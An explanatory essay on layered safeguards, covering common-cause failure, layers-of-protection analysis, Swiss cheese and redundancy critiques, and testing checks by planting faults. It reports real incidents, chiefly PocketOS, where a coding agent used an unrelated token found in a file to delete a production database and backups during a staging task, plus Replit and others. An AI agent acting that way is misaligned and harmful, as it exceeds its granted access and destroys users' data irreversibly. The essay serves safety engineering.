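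Recovery also can't undo an outage. A shop that gets its data back after a day has still lost that day's orders. If recovery is the only check, every faulty list cuts off 50 customers until someone restores their volumes. At one faulty list in 100 nights, that interrupts service for about 180 customers a year. Adding plan review and a first batch reduces the number to about 48.

### One fault that defeats several checks

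Multiplying the three rates is valid only if a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by another more likely. The general formula uses conditional probability, which is the chance of one event given that another has happened. The vertical bar means "given":

P(all three fail) = P(review misses) × P(batch misses | review missed) × P(recovery fails | both missed)

Suppose the reviewer compares the list with the "closed" flag, and the alarm ignores failed attempts to read a volume if its account carries that flag. An engineer might reasonably design the alarm this way to avoid false alarms, since customers who have left are supposed to lose access. When the flag is out of date, the reviewer and the alarm both miss the error every time. Only one of the three checks then reduces the risk, and the chance of serious harm is 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000.

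If the recovery system also relies on the flag, and so does not restore volumes for "closed" accounts, every faulty list leads to serious harm. The chance of serious harm is then 1 in 100, the same as with no checks. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several checks at once.

Usually only some faults are shared in this way. Suppose that one faulty list in ten comes from a fault that defeats all three checks, while the other nine behave as in the table. The chance is then

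0.01 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.42 × 0.05 + 0.1)

or about 1 in 900. The shared fault accounts for 90% of the remaining danger. Even if the reviewer caught every other faulty list, the chance would fall only to 1 in 1,000, so the company would gain far more by finding the shared fault than by training the reviewer.

Checks can also fail together without sharing any component, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Most versions were very reliable, but in a million tests, several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The storage company should therefore expect its true figure to be worse than 1 in 7,900, even if it can't find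 anything its checks have in common.

### Layers-of-protection analysis

Chemical engineers have a standard method for this kind of calculation, called layers-of-protection analysis. According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, it has become much more popular since its Center for Chemical Process Safety published a book on the method in 2001. The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and, as AIChE's *overview of conditional modifiers* explains, combines the frequency of the cause, the chance that each layer fails and the severity of the result:

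accidents per year = causes per year × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails) × …

The analyst then compares the result with the risk the organisation is willing to accept. The method can also show how much more protection a scenario needs (*Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?*, conference talk, 2010).

If the storage company will accept one serious loss every 100 years, its three checks are not enough, because they allow about one every 22 years. The company needs to cut the risk by a further factor of almost five.

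The calculation depends on which safeguards count as layers. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, says a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable to count. An independent safeguard works whatever caused the accident, even if the other layers have failed. An auditable one leaves evidence, such as test results, that it works.

A safeguard may qualify as a layer in one scenario but not in another. A reviewer who relies on the "closed" flag can count as a layer against a faulty name pattern that matches 40,000 volumes, but not against stale flags. Practitioners usually credit a layer only if it fails no more than one time in ten. By that convention, neither the plan review nor the first batch qualifies, and a strict analyst would put the company's risk at 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 7,900.

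*Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* examines a gas pipeline and treats assuming independence as too optimistic when layers share a part, and ignoring a partly dependent layer as too pessimistic. It combines event trees, which follow what happens as each layer works or fails, with fault trees, which trace a layer's failure back to its causes. If the storage company drew a fault tree for each of its checks, the "closed" flag would appear in all three.

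Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* claims only order-of-magnitude accuracy for LOPA, and only when analysts follow the method's rules. It still prefers the judgement of an experienced team for most scenarios.

### The Swiss cheese model and Leveson's criticism

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of layered protection. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up and let a hazard through. Some holes come from active failures, such as an engineer approving a bad list. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which may go unnoticed for years, like the storage company's stale flags.

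Leveson, who also developed the STPA method, objects that such models explain an accident as a chain of failures and make the alignment of the holes look like bad luck. Her examples include the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where toxic gas escaped in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it. None of them worked as intended that night. Leveson attributes this to the plant's drift towards danger under financial pressure, which weakened all the defences together, whereas an analyst who assumed independent failures would have called it an extraordinary coincidence.

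She also points out that accidents can happen when no component has failed. In the Atlassian deletion, for example, an engineer who inspected each part for flaws would have found none.

Leveson's criticism is a convincing argument against multiplying failure rates without asking what the layers share. It is a weaker objection to Reason's Swiss cheese model itself, since one latent condition can open holes in several slices. At the storage company, a budget cut might leave one engineer to review the list, watch the alarm and restore volumes. The three checks would still appear on the company's diagram, but all of them would fail if that engineer were ill.

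### When an extra check makes things worse

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow challenged the third premise. He argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, and that safety devices can add to the complexity. In 1966, a zirconium plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

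The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument in "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004), which describes three ways that adding guards might fail to make nuclear sites safer. An extra guard may turn out to be the thief. Guards may do less because they expect their colleagues to act. And managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

All three could happen at the storage company. Any program that can restore or destroy volumes has a credential that an attacker might steal. A reviewer who knows about the 30-day delay may approve lists after barely reading them. If this raised the reviewer's miss rate from 60% to 95%, the chance of serious harm with all three checks would be about 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 7,900, which is still lower than with recovery alone.

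Greater risk-taking could do more damage. Plan review and the first batch together improve on recovery by a factor of four, but this benefit would disappear if engineers felt so safe that they changed the workflow carelessly and faulty lists became four times as common.

Each new check also has less harm left to prevent. One that halved a risk of 1 in 7,900 would prevent about one serious loss every 16,000 runs. If the new check caused serious losses more often than that, the company would be better off without it.

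Perrow and Sagan establish that these effects occur, but their cases don't show how large the effects usually are. A company has to find that out for its own checks.

### Diverse checks and planted faults

One reply to Sagan and Perrow is to make each check depend on something different. The storage company's reviewer could look at bank payments, and the alarm could count every failed attempt to read a volume, regardless of the account's flag. The recovery system could restore a volume for anyone who proves ownership. A stale flag would then not cause any of them to fail. Using different people and credentials for each check would also help. The Five Eyes agencies similarly advise against relying on any single mechanism.

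The company can also test each check separately by planting faults. It could create volumes for fictitious current customers, add them to the list and see whether the reviewer objects. To test the first batch, it would let those volumes through the review. To test recovery, it would delete them and ask an engineer to restore them. If 59 restorations in a row succeeded, the company could be reasonably confident that recovery fails less than 5% of the time, although this wouldn't show whether real customers notice a loss.

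Testing the checks separately prevents a strong one from hiding a useless one. Podala Narasimha proposes the same approach for Kubernetes agents. If the company repeats the reviewer's test after introducing the 30-day delay, it can also measure whether the reviewer has become less careful. The company can remove any check that catches nothing in these tests, which reduces some of the complexity that worries Perrow.

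Testing each check separately can't establish that they fail independently, so the company should also record which planted faults get past more than one check. Suppose it shows the same 100 faulty lists to both the reviewer and the alarm, which miss 60% and 42% of them. If their misses were independent, about 25 lists would get past both. If 40 do, the two checks are probably failing for a common reason. Confirming the figure of 1 in 7,900 from real operations instead would take almost 24,000 runs without a serious loss, or about 65 years.

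### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and apparently all the recent backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X, which the web host ETC Maryland has reproduced.

The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion command. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

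Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates this to Friday 24 April, which fits Crane's post the next day. PocketOS's own backups were on the same volume. Crane restored the latest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

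Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway then recovered it, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Both men say the recovery took 30 minutes, counting from a later conversation rather than from Crane's first message.

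Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

Other accounts record a permanent loss. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported significant gaps, which was accurate while PocketOS was running on the old backup. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". The later statements that the data was recovered are better evidence, because Crane confirmed the recovery even though he had been angry with Railway the day before. However, Railway is the only source for the claim that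 every record came back.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but admitted that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong about environments but may be right about operations, since none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to managing domains. If PocketOS needed the token for its live domains, even a narrower one might have let the agent delete the live volume.

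| Check | Was it there? | Would it have been enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Only as written rules, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested | No, because nothing enforced the rules |
| Human review | Railway's interface asked for no confirmation | Perhaps, but the command showed a volume identifier and not the word "production" |
| Cautious execution | A separate staging environment, but a token that reached beyond it | Only if the agent had found no token that could delete the live volume; small batches would not have helped with a single volume |
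| Fail-safe final command | A 48-hour delay for deletions made in Railway's dashboard, but not for this command | Yes, because Crane noticed within minutes and could have cancelled the deletion |

The table shows why a check that works in one incident may fail in the next. The 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS because its founder noticed at once, but it would not have helped a company whose agent deleted an archive that nobody opened until the following week.

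The token gave access to both the live data and PocketOS's backups, so one fault was enough to lose both. It did not give access to the separate "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site for events such as hardware failures. Kaya and colleagues credit Railway's own backups with saving the data.

PocketOS could not have counted on those copies beforehand. In *Database Recovery*, another customer, persone950, asked for help on Railway's forum after deleting a database by mistake. Railway's support bot answered that the company doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions. Another customer, docrocket-mad, received a similar answer in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and cited the PocketOS recovery in reply. In layers-of-protection terms, the disaster backups were effective and independent, but customers could not audit them and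 had no right to use them. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its programming interface and to the backups.

### What incidents cannot prove

In the PocketOS incident and two similar cases that Kaya and colleagues mention, the data survived somewhere the agent couldn't reach. Replit's rollback restored Lemkin's data, and Amazon restored the database of DataTalks.Club from an internal copy after a coding agent deleted it in February 2026. These cases don't prove that recovery matters more than the earlier checks, because they became public only after those checks had failed. If a reviewer had refused the PocketOS command, Crane would have had no incident to post about, so published incidents make the earlier checks look worse than they are.

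Near misses also go unrecorded. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose developers had switched off approval for their coding agents. Two agents deleted tables in production systems. Both tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the organisation didn't treat the deletions as security incidents. Nobody can calculate a catch rate from recorded incidents alone, without counts of such cases and of the runs in which a check worked.

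Reports of agent incidents are often inaccurate. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compared 253 of them with more detailed sources. They corrected 76 and found two that the sources contradicted. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) would rate the evidence about PocketOS more highly if the company had kept matching records of the agent's instructions, its commands, the credentials, the backups and the losses.

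Experiments can resolve some questions that reports leave open. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. In their version of the Replit case, running the software's tests wiped the live database because the tests shared it. Current models destroyed the data in about half the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the data survived all 15 sessions. This is good evidence that separating the databases would have been enough to protect the data in that situation, whatever the agent decided to do.

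An experiment that removes one cause at a time doesn't measure how several checks work together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found no controlled comparison of the containment practices it recommends. Kaya and colleagues came closer by testing permissions, a denylist and backups in combination, but they used scripted mistakes. Their trials with live agents included neither prepared backups nor a human reviewer.
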